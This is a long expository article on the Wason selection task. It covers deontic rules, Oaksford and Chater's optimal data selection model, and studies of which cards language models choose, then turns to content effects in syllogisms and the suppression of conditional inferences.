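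The task is much easier with some everyday rules. In 1982 Griggs and Cox used a rule about the legal drinking age, and in 1994 Kris Kirby published a version with the rule "If a person is drinking beer, they must be over 21". Four of Kirby's cards represented bar customers: one drinking beer, one drinking ginger ale, one aged 22 and one aged 19. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 19-year-old.

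In Kirby's experiment, 91% chose the beer drinker and 86% chose the 19-year-old, while 7% chose the 22-year-old and nobody chose the ginger ale. So at least 70% must have chosen both relevant cards and neither of the others.

People also do well with rules they have never met, so knowing drinking laws and being able to imagine someone breaking them doesn't seem to fully explain their success. In an experiment by Leda Cosmides, participants imagined enforcing a tribal rule that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. They learned that cassava root was an aphrodisiac reserved for married men, who had tattoos. The puzzle, according to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, is that people seem to use knowledge that is more general than particular memories but more concrete than formal logic.

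Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that this knowledge consists of permission schemas, general patterns people have learned for situations where an action requires a condition, such as being old enough or having a vaccination. When a rule fits the pattern, people use the schema to decide whom to check: anyone who takes the action and anyone who hasn't met the condition. Cosmides proposed, more narrowly, that people have an evolved ability to reason about social exchange, and in particular to detect cheaters who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it.

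On both accounts, people don't become logical when they think about bars, and reversing the rule shows this. Suppose an immigration officer enforces the rule "If a passenger has been inoculated against cholera, then they may enter the country". The officer should check passengers who are entering and passengers who have not been inoculated. These are the B and not-A cards, which are not the logically correct choice and which people rarely choose together in the abstract task. Participants choose them when they take the officer's role. When they take the role of a traveler, who could be cheated by being refused entry after the injection, they choose A and not-B, even though the sentence and its logical form are the same.

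A more basic difference between these tasks and Wason's original is the kind of rule they use. "If there is an A, there is a 2" is a descriptive rule. It describes what is the case, and a single exception makes it false. The drinking-age rule is deontic, meaning that it governs what people must or may do. A 19-year-old with a beer breaks the rule but doesn't make it false. Ken Manktelow and David Over argued that participants in the deontic versions are therefore looking for violators of a rule they accept, whereas participants in the original are testing whether a rule is true. Cosmides's own results support the distinction. When she asked people to find out whether a deontic rule was in force, they chose cards much as people do in the abstract task.

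If people are looking for violators, their choices should depend on how likely they are to find one and how much finding one matters. Oaksford and Chater model this with expected utility, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. In their model, catching a violator adds 5 units of utility and turning over any card subtracts 0.1. Only two cards can reveal a violator, so only those two are worth turning over.

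Kirby's bar experiment tested this idea. He added customers aged 12 and 4, who are also under age but less likely than the 19-year-old to be drinking beer. He also told some participants that they could be fired for offending innocent customers, and others that they could be fired for missing a guilty one.

| Instructions | Check the 19-year-old | Check the 12-year-old | Check the 4-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
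| No special warning | 86% | 76% | 71% |
| Don't offend the innocent | 81% | 47% | 39% |
| Don't miss the guilty | 97% | 86% | 80% |

Neither logic nor a simple rule to look for cheaters gives a reason to treat the three ages differently. The utility model predicts the pattern, but its close numerical fit calls for some caution because Oaksford and Chater chose its values to suit the experiment, including a probability of 0.4 that a 4-year-old in the bar is ignoring the rule.

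A later experiment counts more directly against the evolutionary account. Perham and Oaksford gave people the rule "If you clean up blood, then you must wear gloves" and asked them to look for cheaters, people who wore gloves without cleaning up blood. They could also check whether anyone was at risk from cleaning up blood without gloves. According to Oaksford and Chater's *Précis*, the evolutionary approach predicts that a threatening word like "blood" would, if anything, make people more likely to check for this danger. But participants checked for it less often than when the rule was about cleaning up packaging. The utility model can explain this if people dislike the prospect of encountering blood.

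### Optimal data selection

Utilities explain the deontic versions but not the original task, where nobody gains anything by finding a card with an A but no 2. Oaksford and Chater propose that people doing the original task choose the cards they expect to be most informative. They call this optimal data selection, after a branch of statistics about choosing the best experiments.

The person in their model compares two hypotheses. Either the rule holds, so that every A has a 2 on the other side, or there is no connection between letters and numbers. The calculation needs three probabilities:

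- the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start;
- 10% of cards have an A, so P(A) = 0.1;
- 20% of the cards without an A have a 2, so P(B|not-A) = 0.2.

If there is no connection, 20% of the cards with an A have a 2 as well.

Uncertainty is measurable in bits. For two hypotheses with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The uncertainty is 1 bit when the two hypotheses are equally likely, as with a fair coin, and 0 when one of them is certain. A card's expected information gain is how much turning it over reduces this uncertainty, averaged over what might be on the back.

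If the rule holds, the A card certainly has a 2 on the back, and if there is no connection, the chance is 0.2. Since the hypotheses are equally likely, the overall chance of a 2 is (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. Finding a 2 would raise the probability of the rule from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 and leave 0.65 bits of uncertainty. The chance of finding another number is 0.4, and this would refute the rule and leave no uncertainty. The expected uncertainty after turning the card is therefore 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.39 bits, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits.

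The same steps work for the other cards.

| Card | Possible back | Chance if the rule holds | Chance if no connection | Probability of the rule afterwards | Expected gain from the card (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| | not 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | |
| 2 | A | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| | not A | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.42 | |
| 7 | A | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| | not A | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 | |
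| K | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| | not 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | |

The order is A, 2, 7, K, the same order in which people choose the cards. The 2 can't refute the rule, but it can give evidence about it, because an A is more than three times as likely to be behind a 2 if the rule holds than if it doesn't. The 7 could refute the rule, but there is only a 5% chance that it will, and otherwise the person learns almost nothing.

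Oaksford and Chater give the example of testing whether people bitten by vampire bats develop pointed teeth. It makes sense to ask people with pointed teeth whether a bat has bitten them. Asking people with ordinary teeth seems futile, even though finding one who had been bitten would refute the hypothesis.

A search for the most informative evidence can therefore look like confirmation bias. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general mathematical setting. There, the observation that minimizes the chance of choosing the wrong hypothesis also provides the most information, and the best strategy is to favor confirming evidence.

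### What happens when A and B are common

The result depends on A and 2 both being rare. Suppose instead that half of the cards have an A, and that half of the cards without an A have a 2. The expected gains become 0.31 bits for the A, 0.31 for the 7, 0.02 for the 2 and 0 for the K. The 7 is now much more useful, because if there is no connection between A and 2, it has an even chance of having an A on the back. The most informative cards are then the A and the 7, which are also the cards that logic recommends.

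Oaksford and Chater argue that people assume rarity by default, because most everyday categories cover few things. For example, most objects are neither ravens nor black. McKenzie and colleagues provide independent evidence for this. They showed people data on university applicants and asked them to complete an "if" sentence. When few applicants had high test scores and few got in, participants preferred "if applicants have high SAT scores, they will be accepted". When low scores and rejections were rare, they preferred to say that if applicants had low scores, they would be rejected.

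The assumption also offers a different explanation of matching bias. "Not a 2" describes far more cards than "a 2", so negating a rule's consequent makes it common, and the card that could refute the rule becomes more informative. To test this explanation against matching, Yama told participants that Rh-negative blood was rare and Rh-positive blood common, and gave them a rule of the form "if A, then not Rh-positive". Matching predicts that people will choose the Rh-positive card, because it is named in the rule, while optimal data selection predicts that they will choose the rare Rh-negative card. Yama's results mostly agreed with the second prediction.

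Other researchers changed the probabilities directly. Kirby asked people to check cards that had a number from 0 to 1,000 on one side and a plus or minus sign on the other. The share of people who chose the not-B card rose from 49% when the rule was about cards with a 0 to 73% when it was about cards with any number from 1 to 1,000. The share who chose the A card fell from 78% to 55%. Optimal data selection predicts both changes. Kirby had predicted the increase by assuming that people look only for counterexamples, but that assumption doesn't explain the decrease.

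In another experiment, Oaksford and colleagues let people pick several cards from B and not-B stacks. The more common B was, the fewer B cards and the more not-B cards they picked. The effect remained when the stacks were the same size, so a preference for the smaller stack can't fully explain it.

Oberauer and colleagues ran three experiments in 1999 and found the predicted trends in the first but no effect of probability in the other two. Oaksford and Chater reply that participants in those two experiments knew the proportions in a large pack, but the four cards came from a smaller random sample whose proportions might have differed. Oaksford and Wakefield later used the third experiment's materials without the intermediate sample, and showed participants 40 cards one at a time so that they could see how common each type was. They found the predicted effects. Probability clearly can influence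 people's choices, but people may need to experience the frequencies rather than just read a number in the instructions.

### Criticisms of the theory

Some critics objected to the 1994 model itself. It gives the K card a gain of exactly zero, and Donald Laming complained that Oaksford and Chater had chosen their hypotheses to get this result. The overall proportion of 2s also depends on whether the rule is true, which is odd. Evans and Over argued that the theory was wrong as a standard of good reasoning and couldn't explain Kirby's results. Kirby had told participants that the computer printing the cards sometimes made mistakes, so they already knew that a rule without exceptions was false. In *Rational explanation of the selection task*, Oaksford and Chater (1996) answered Evans and Over that an equivalent measure met their first objection and a modified model met their second.

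Their revised model keeps the proportion of 2s fixed and allows exceptions to the rule, usually 10%. The values that best fit the 34 pooled experiments are 0.22 for P(A) and 0.27 for P(B). With these values, the expected gains are 0.32 bits for the A, 0.20 for the 2, 0.07 for the 7 and 0.04 for the K. This is closer to people's choices than the worked example above, in which the gain for the 2 is barely higher than for the 7.

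Oaksford and Chater also compared the revised information model with mental model theory, which explains the usual choices by the possibilities people picture when they hear the rule. With two adjustable values per experiment, each theory fitted all but one of the 34 experiments. Across all the experiments together, only the information model fitted acceptably. Neither fitted well overall when the rules contained negations.

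A harder objection is that the experimenter asks about four cards, whereas in the theory they are a sample from a larger pack. If the rule concerns only these four, participants need to turn over the A and the 7 to find out whether it is true, however rare As are. Wason raised this point with Oaksford and Chater in 1995. They reply that no meaningful scientific hypothesis is about only four objects, and that Wason had presented the task as a study of how people test generalizations. This reasonably explains why participants might think of a larger pack, but participants who do so are giving a good answer to a somewhat different question from the one the experimenter asked.

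*On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* sorts 16 competing theories into those based on meanings, logical rules, rules for particular kinds of content, heuristics, probabilities and neural models. Its meta-analysis of 228 experiments rejected all but two, neither of which is based on probability. One is an early theory by Johnson-Laird and Wason, in which people start with the cards that fit the rule and sometimes then realize that counterexamples matter. The other, from *The Abstract Selection Task* (Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder, 2007), attributes some answers to inference and others to separate decisions about each card.

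Johnson-Laird helped write the meta-analysis and develop one of the surviving theories, and Klauer has disputed the meta-analysis's methods. But both sides agree that researchers had let theories of the task multiply without comparing them comprehensively. Kellen and Klauer make this complaint in an abstract quoted by *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020).

If choosing A and 2 is rational, it is also puzzling that people who choose A and 7 tend to be more intelligent, and that people choose A and 7 more often when they discuss the task in groups. In Moshman and Geil's group experiment, nearly every group included someone who had initially chosen the not-B card and could explain why. Oaksford and Chater suspect that discussion changes how people interpret the task, by persuading them that the rule allows no exceptions and applies only to the four cards. They suggest testing this by asking participants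 before and after the discussion what they think the rule means.

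## Which cards do language models choose?

Like people, language models are more accurate on rules about what someone must do than on rules about letters and numbers. The best models in published tests solve nearly all the problems about what someone must do and most of the problems about letters and numbers, which very few people manage. Weaker models make many of the same mistakes as people, and some that people rarely make.

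### Early experiments

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen and colleagues gave people and five models three kinds of rules. Realistic rules described ordinary situations, arbitrary rules linked unrelated things, and nonsense rules used invented words. The models included GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2.

People and models had to choose exactly two cards. There are six possible pairs, so a random guess is right about 17% of the time. Requiring two cards made the answers easy to compare, but it prevented anyone from choosing only the A card, as a third of Wason's early participants had done.

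All five models did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of them. People as a group did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the others. The models were generally more accurate than the people, and two of the larger ones beat chance even on arbitrary rules.

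The errors of models and people were less alike. People most often chose A and B, the two cards named in the rule. Models chose this pair less often than people did, and more often combined the not-A card with either the B or the not-B card. This difference depends partly on the scoring. Lampinen and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers, and corrected for how probable each answer was without the problem. When they left out the correction, some models' errors looked more like people's.

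A realistic rule may be familiar, social or both. *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (Seals and Shalin, 2023) separated these properties with 350 problems, which included familiar and unfamiliar rules of both social and non-social kinds. For example, "If people are driving, they must have a license" is a familiar social rule, which becomes unfamiliar if "a license" is replaced with "a book bag".

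The study's four main models had about 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. They solved about 30% of the problems with social rules, compared with at least 70% for people in earlier studies. The models did better on social rules than on non-social ones, but familiarity made no detectable difference.

Seals and Shalin also tried adding descriptions of what was on the front of each card, what kind of thing was on the back, or both. None of these descriptions helped. With realistic rules the models did best without them, and with rules whose two halves had been swapped they made no difference. The human studies gave no reason to expect these results. The models also chose an antecedent card less reliably than people did. Nearly everyone chooses at least one, whatever the rule is about, but how often the models did so depended on the content and the format.

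Larger models of that time made mistakes too. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) gave GPT-4 the rule that if a card shows a multiple of 4, the color on the other side is yellow. GPT-4 chose the 16, 50, 30 and yellow cards, but only the 16 was necessary. It left out the red and green cards, which could have had a multiple of 4 on the back. It also left out the 23, although 50 and 30 aren't multiples of 4 either.

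Concrete versions of the task did not always help either. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) included easier versions of three classic problems, including Wason's. A problem about AIDS was the only one whose easier version helped most of the models.

### A test with duties and descriptions

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent and most detailed test. It uses 80 problems with deontic rules, such as "If the lamp is on, then the visitor must enter the room", and 80 with descriptive rules, such as "If a number is prime, then the opposite side has a lowercase letter". Each set contains 20 original rules and three variants of each rule, made by adding "not" to the antecedent, the consequent or both.

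They tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Four were reasoning models, which had room to write at least 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering. The other five had to answer immediately unless the prompt asked them to reason step by step.

Models were asked which cards to flip "to verify if the following rule holds true" and told not to turn over more than required. They could choose any number of cards, but an answer counted as correct only if it included both required cards and no others. Random choice among the 16 possible combinations would therefore be correct about 6% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt included no worked examples and no request to reason step by step.

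| Model | Reasoning model? | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Yes | 98.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Yes | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 67.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 77.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 58.8 | 28.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | No | 36.2 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 17.5 | 12.5 |

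Every model did better on the deontic rules, even when Abe and colleagues changed the prompt. The advantage ranged from 5 to 41 percentage points across all the prompts. The smallest differences are weak evidence on their own. For example, Gemma 3 4B's advantage in the table is the difference between 14 correct answers and 10.

The descriptive scores are also high by human standards, since fewer than 10% of people solve the original task. But Abe and colleagues relied on published human results and did not give their own problems to people. Half of their descriptive rules have a negated consequent, which makes the usual human choice correct. The overall percentages are therefore not directly comparable with the results for Wason's original rule.

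Asking a model to reason step by step had mixed effects. OLMo 2 32B improved on both kinds of rules, from 36% to 58% on deontic rules and from 21% to 41% on descriptive ones. Gemma 3 12B got worse on both, falling from 59% to 44% and from 29% to 10%. Llama 3.3 70B improved on deontic rules and got worse on descriptive ones. So the reasoning models' high scores do not show that writing out steps helps every model.

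Worked examples could also change a model's choices in odd ways. OLMo 2 32B normally chose the A card for 80% of the deontic rules without negations. After seeing two worked examples, it never chose the A card for these rules and nearly always chose both consequent cards. People hardly ever leave out both antecedent cards.

### Matching or confirmation?

The negations make it possible to compare matching with confirmation, as Evans and Lynch did. The difference is clearest when both halves of a rule are negated. For "If the lamp is not on, then the visitor must not enter the room", confirmation favors the cards showing the lamp off and the visitor staying out, while matching favors those showing the lamp on and the visitor entering. The correct cards are the ones showing the lamp off and the visitor entering.

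The next table shows how often gpt-oss-20b chose each card for the deontic rules. The percentages cover 20 problems of each form. The cards are labelled as in the lamp example, and bold marks the correct ones.

| Rule | Lamp on | Lamp off | Visitor enters | Visitor stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If on, must enter | **100%** | 0% | 45% | **55%** |
| If on, must not enter | **100%** | 0% | **95%** | 5% |
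| If not on, must enter | 20% | **80%** | 60% | **40%** |
| If not on, must not enter | 10% | **90%** | **90%** | 10% |

Simple confirmation bias doesn't fit these results. It predicts that the model will choose the visitor staying out whenever the rule forbids entering, but the model did so at most 10% of the time. Pure matching doesn't fit either, because it predicts the same choices in every row.

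Between the two visitor cards, the model chose the one named in the rule 72.5% of the time on average, and the correct one 70% of the time. So being named in the rule influenced its choice about as much as being correct did. It chose much more accurately between the lamp cards, where people also cope best with negation.

Two of Google's Gemma models made choices closer to people's on the descriptive rules. For rules without negations, Gemma 3 27B chose the card named in the consequent 90% of the time and never chose the other consequent card, which could refute the rule. When the consequent contained "not", it chose the named card 95% of the time and again never chose the other consequent card. People also tend to choose the named card whether or not the consequent contains "not".

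Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, made nearly the same choices as people on the simplest rules. It chose A and B in 55% of these problems and only A in the other 45%, compared with 46% and 33% of Wason's early participants. But when the antecedent was negated, the model chose the card named in it 85% to 90% of the time and the correct card only about half the time, whereas most people switch to the correct card.

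Abe and colleagues conclude that matching bias explains the errors better than confirmation bias does. This is a fair summary for several models, but gpt-oss-120b and the two Qwen models made almost no errors on deontic rules, so there is little for either bias to explain in those cases.

### Where the reasoning models differ

On descriptive rules, the reasoning models tended to err by turning over unnecessary cards. They chose these cards more often when the rule did not name them, so their errors were often not matching errors. The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, chose both correct cards in 95% of the descriptive problems, so most of its errors were choosing too many cards, whereas people typically overlook the card that could refute the rule.

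Some of the extra choices may be reasonable. For example, one rule was that if a card doesn't show a musical note, there is no word for a feeling on its other side. The visible sides were a musical note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast", and the answer key was the percent sign and "Sad". Both gpt-oss models also chose "Fast".

The "Fast" card does not show a musical note, so the rule applies to it too, and the back could show a word for a feeling. Taken literally, the rule therefore requires turning the card over. This problem doesn't arise in Wason's task, because participants know that every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The basic prompt in this experiment gave no such information.

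The same reading could explain why gpt-oss-120b chose the not-A card for 40% of the plain descriptive rules. If the rule is that a prime number has a lowercase letter on the opposite side, a card showing 8 would break it if there were a 7 on the back. If the rule is that a prime number does *not* have a lowercase letter on the opposite side, a 7 behind the 8 would not break it, and the model never chose the not-A card for rules of this form.

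This explanation is incomplete, because it also predicts that the model would choose the card with a false antecedent more often when only the antecedent is negated, and gpt-oss-120b chose that card just 5% of the time. Still, it's a reason to be careful with the model's score of 70%, since some answers counted as errors may come from reading the rule more literally than the researchers intended. Adding a sentence about what is on each side of the cards would test this.

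### Why are deontic rules easier?

According to *a summary of 16 theories of the selection task*, the psychologist Rips suggested two possible reasons why people do better with realistic rules. Realistic content may remind them of violations they know about, or it may lead them to reason with concepts such as permission. The first explanation depends on familiarity, and the second on the rule's deontic meaning, which linguists call its modality.

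Familiarity with the particular rule seems unimportant for models. One of the deontic rules in Abe and colleagues' test says that if the car is not in front of the building, the lawyer needs to file the document with the court. The models are unlikely to have learned this rule from their training text, yet five of the nine chose the correct cards. Seals and Shalin's models also did as well with unfamiliar social rules as with familiar ones, but they solved so few problems that a benefit from familiarity might have been hard to detect.

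Modality may not be responsible, because Abe and colleagues' deontic and descriptive rules differ in content as well as in whether they contain "must". The deontic rules are about guards, visitors and lawyers, while the descriptive rules are about numbers, symbols and words on cards. A better comparison would keep the same content and change only the verb, from "If the lamp is on, then the visitor enters the room" to "If the lamp is on, then the visitor must enter the room".

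The deontic and descriptive cards also differ in how they express negation. One deontic card read "Document not filed", which states the violation explicitly, whereas a descriptive problem used "Bicycle" for something that is not a musical instrument. Explicit negations eliminate matching bias in people, so they might help models as well. Ambiguity about what is on the back of a card also affects the descriptive rules more, since a card about a visitor doesn't show whether the lamp is on.

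Modal words can influence a model's answers in other tasks. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) found that models tended to answer "yes" to questions in ordinary propositional logic. They did so slightly less for claims about what is possible, and leaned toward "no" for claims about what is necessary. This suggests that part of the deontic advantage could come from a general response to words such as "must", although these claims were not rules about duties.

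The wording of the question is a further complication. Experimenters normally ask people to look for violators of a deontic rule, but Abe and colleagues asked models to verify whether the rule "holds true". Violating a deontic rule does not make it false, so if the question is taken literally, no card could show that the rule is false.

The answer key nevertheless required the cards that could reveal a violation, and gpt-oss-120b chose only these in all 80 problems. It apparently understood the question as a request to find violators, unlike the people whom Cosmides asked whether a deontic rule was in force. But people might also understand "holds true" as a question about violations, so it is not yet clear that people and models differ here. Giving both groups the same rules with each question would show whether they do.

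The answer key can matter a lot when a rule gives permission. Abe and colleagues left out rules such as "If the lamp is on, then the visitor is allowed to enter the room" because nothing on the cards could violate them. A visitor may stay out when the lamp is on, and the rule doesn't forbid entering when it is off. Seals and Shalin's swapped social rules have this form, with the requirement first and the permitted benefit second, and their models did much worse on these than on ordinary social rules. But people often understand a permission to mean "only if", as they did with the rule about cholera vaccinations, and then check different cards. If a model did the same, marking it by logical form would count a human-like answer as a mistake.

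### Content effects in other tasks

A content effect occurs when the subject matter of an argument influences judgments about its logic. The selection task is an awkward way to measure this because changing the content often changes the kind of rule as well. Syllogisms, such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C", make it easier to change the content while keeping the logical form the same.

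In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked models whether syllogisms were valid. One valid syllogism has the premises that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, and the conclusion that some dogs are cats. The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises if there are any canines. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 32B was right when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

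| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid | 68% | 98% |

Believable conclusions made the model 39 percentage points more accurate on valid arguments and 31 points less accurate on invalid ones. The content effect, the average of these two differences, was 35 points. When the model reasoned step by step, the effect fell to about 10 points. For Qwen 3 14B, a reasoning model, it fell from 21 points to 1.

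The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between answering "valid" and answering "invalid", and did the same for "true" and "false". The two differences were similar, and adding the true-false difference to the model's activity could change its judgments of validity. Models in which the two differences were more similar also had larger content effects.

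Written reasoning does not always remove the effect. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) prompted models to reason step by step and ignore whether the statements were plausible. The models often gave reasoning that sounded logical but ended in the believable answer. The difference from Bertolazzi and colleagues' results may be due to the choice of models or the 512-token limit on each response.

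Reducing content effects is now a goal for language models. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that rewarded systems for judging syllogisms accurately and for having a small content effect. This standard is closer to logic than to human reasoning, so a model that imitated people perfectly would lose points for showing their content effects.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for how models acquire these effects. Models may copy mistakes that people make in the training text, or favoring believable conclusions may help a model predict text, since most of what people write is believable. People might rely on belief for a similar reason, because most situations they encounter are familiar. Comparing answers alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but changing the training data could help.

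### Newer models and the rarity of A and B

All the models in Abe and colleagues' test date from 2024 or 2025. No published experiment seems to have tested the leading models of 2026 on the selection task. A model that improves on gpt-oss-120b would probably solve most of these problems, but solving them would not show whether its remaining errors resemble people's.

Related tests on newer models give mixed results. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapted another of Wason's tasks, in which participants look for a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers, to examine whether models propose sets that fit their current guess. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise their beliefs when new evidence conflicts with them, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of a model and a type of reasoning. GPT-5.1 showed a large bias on one type and a much smaller one on the other.

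*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that can search for information and found a confirmation effect of 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and no detectable effect for Opus 5. "Confirmation bias" means something different in each of these studies, and none measures which cards a model would turn over. Still, the results show that recent models can differ greatly from one another, so one model's choices in the card task may not be typical.

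There also seems to be no published test of whether models choose B less often and not-B more often as A and B become more common, as the theory of optimal data selection predicts. *Probabilistic Effects in Data Selection* (Oaksford, Chater and Grainger, 1999) reports four experiments of this kind on people. In the first, 128 participants saw rules about everyday things whose frequency the researchers had measured beforehand, and the results partly agreed with the theory. The same materials would work with a language model.

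The existing negation results can't replace such a test. Consider the rule "If a number is a multiple of 3, then the opposite side does not show a musical instrument". Matching predicts that a model will choose the violin card because the rule mentions instruments. Optimal data selection also predicts this choice, because instruments are rare among the things a card could show. Rarity is a less likely explanation for choices between lowercase and uppercase letters, since neither category is obviously rare. A rule that names the more common of two categories, as in Yama's experiment on blood types, would distinguish the two explanations.

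High accuracy also makes an effect of rarity hard to detect. A model that almost always chooses A and not-B can hardly choose not-B more often when B becomes common. An effect would be easier to detect if the model were asked to turn over only one card, or to rank all four by how informative each is likely to be.

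## Do people and models withdraw a conclusion when they learn of a further condition?

People often withdraw a modus ponens conclusion when they learn of something that might prevent it. The language models tested in 2024 usually kept the conclusion, in line with classical logic. Other tests use rules that openly allow exceptions, such as "birds fly", so classical logic doesn't justify ignoring an exception. Models do well on some of these tests and badly on others.

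### Byrne's experiment

In *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, Byrne (1989) gave three groups of college students some facts about a woman's study habits. The first group read one conditional, "If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library." The second group also read "If she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library." The third group read the essay sentence and "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library."

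The students then learned one more fact, for example that she has an essay to finish. They chose one of three answers for what *necessarily* followed if the premises were true: she will study late in the library, she will not, or she may or may not. The table gives the percentage who drew each inference about the essay and the library, as reported in *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (Dietz Saldanha and Kakas, 2020).

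| Inference | Essay only | Essay and textbook | Essay and open library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 96% | 96% | 38% |
| Modus tollens | 92% | 96% | 33% |
| Affirming the consequent | 71% | 13% | 54% |
| Denying the antecedent | 46% | 4% | 63% |

People reasoned more logically after reading the sentence about the textbook. It gave them another reason she might be in the library, so few of them concluded from her being there that she had an essay to write.

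The library sentence instead led most people to stop drawing the two valid inferences. Classical logic is monotonic, so adding a premise can never make a valid argument invalid. If the first conditional and the premise that she has an essay to write imply that she will study late, they still imply it after someone mentions the library's opening hours. The textbook and library sentences also have the same logical form, so people must have been responding to their content.

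The answer options may have contributed to the result, because none of them said that she would study late *provided that the library was open*. But other experiments have found the effect too. *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, by Cariani and Rips, reviews experiments from six papers that asked people whether a conclusion followed, not how confident they were in it. Typically, only about half of the participants accepted modus ponens after reading a further condition like the one about the library.

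### Disabling conditions and alternative causes

Psychologists call anything that can stop a cause from having its usual effect a disabling condition. A closed library is one, because she could have an essay to write and still not study late there. Disabling conditions cast doubt on inferences by modus ponens and modus tollens. A textbook is an alternative cause, because it could lead her to study late even if she has no essay. Alternative causes cast doubt on inferences by affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent.

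People can think of disabling conditions and alternative causes without help. *Neural correlates of causal power judgments* gives the example "If Marilyn takes SSRI medication, then her depression will lift" (SSRIs are a type of antidepressant). When people reason from a cause to its effect, they think of disabling conditions, and the more they think of, the less willing they are to accept the conclusion. When they reason from an effect to its cause, they think of alternative causes.

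However, knowing about a disabling condition has a less reliable effect than reading about one. Cariani and Rips used four conditionals that earlier research had found to have many disabling conditions, including "If Jenny turned on the air conditioner, then she felt cool". Their participants still accepted modus ponens 93% to 100% of the time. Cariani and Rips told them to decide whether the conclusion "logically follows", whereas participants in the earlier research were encouraged to reason as they would in everyday life and to rate how sure they were. A few experiments with strict instructions did find lower acceptance without an added premise. In one of these, on controversial topics, acceptance fell to 71%.

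### Why do people withdraw the conclusion?

Byrne's original explanation, based on mental model theory, was that people merge the two conditionals into one: "If she has an essay to finish *and* the library stays open, she will study late." The essay alone is then not enough to conclude that she will study late. When people are given the textbook sentence, they join the two reasons with "or", so the essay is still enough.

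*The suppression of Modus Ponens as a case of pragmatic preconditional reasoning* (Bonnefon and Hilton, 2002) cites a later study in which only a minority of people merged the conditionals. More often, people first concluded that she would study late and then corrected themselves. This fits better with a revised account, tested in *Counterexamples and the suppression of inferences* (Byrne and colleagues, 1999), in which the further condition makes people think of a counterexample, such as an evening when she has an essay to write but the library is closed.

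Another approach replaces classical logic with a non-monotonic logic, in which new premises can overturn old conclusions. Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen proposed that people understand the first conditional as "If she has an essay to finish *and nothing abnormal happens*, she will study late". In their account, people also assume that the reasons and obstacles they know about are the only ones.

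This assumption explains the other three inferences as well as modus ponens. If an essay is the only reason to study late and there are no obstacles, she will study late if and only if she has an essay, and all four inferences follow. The textbook sentence changes the condition to having an essay *or* a textbook to read, so only modus ponens and modus tollens follow. With the library sentence, she must have an essay *and* the library must be open, so only the other two inferences follow. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) uses a formal version of this idea to reproduce the effect of the textbook sentence.

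The approach correctly predicts which inferences become less popular, but not how popular each one is. In the library group, for example, 46% did not infer from her studying late that she had an essay to write. Cariani and Rips also ask why people would assume that they know every obstacle, when the possible obstacles seem endless. Alicia might stay dry in the rain because she has an umbrella, is indoors, is under a tree or is wearing a raincoat. They suggest that the assumption comes from the rules of conversation, since a cooperative speaker who knew of other obstacles would have mentioned them.

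#### Doubting the premise

On the probabilistic account, people withdraw the conclusion because they have become less confident in the first conditional. Suppose a student thinks that if the woman has an essay and the library is open, the probability that she will study late there is 0.95. If the library is closed, the probability is 0. At first the student takes it for granted that the library will be open, so P(B|A) is 0.95. The library sentence then makes the student wonder, and the chance of its being open drops to 0.6. If the opening hours don't depend on her essay,

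P(B|A) = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.57.

The student is certain that she has an essay, so the probability that she will study late is also 0.57. "May or may not" is now the sensible choice among Byrne's three answers. Modus ponens is still probabilistically valid, because the conclusion is no more uncertain than the conditional.

The same change affects modus tollens. Suppose there is an even chance that she has an essay, and that she never studies late without one. The student learns that she will not study late. Before the library sentence, the probability that she has no essay is

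0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

After it, the probability is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.43) = 0.70.

Her absence is weaker evidence about the essay once a closed library could also explain it.
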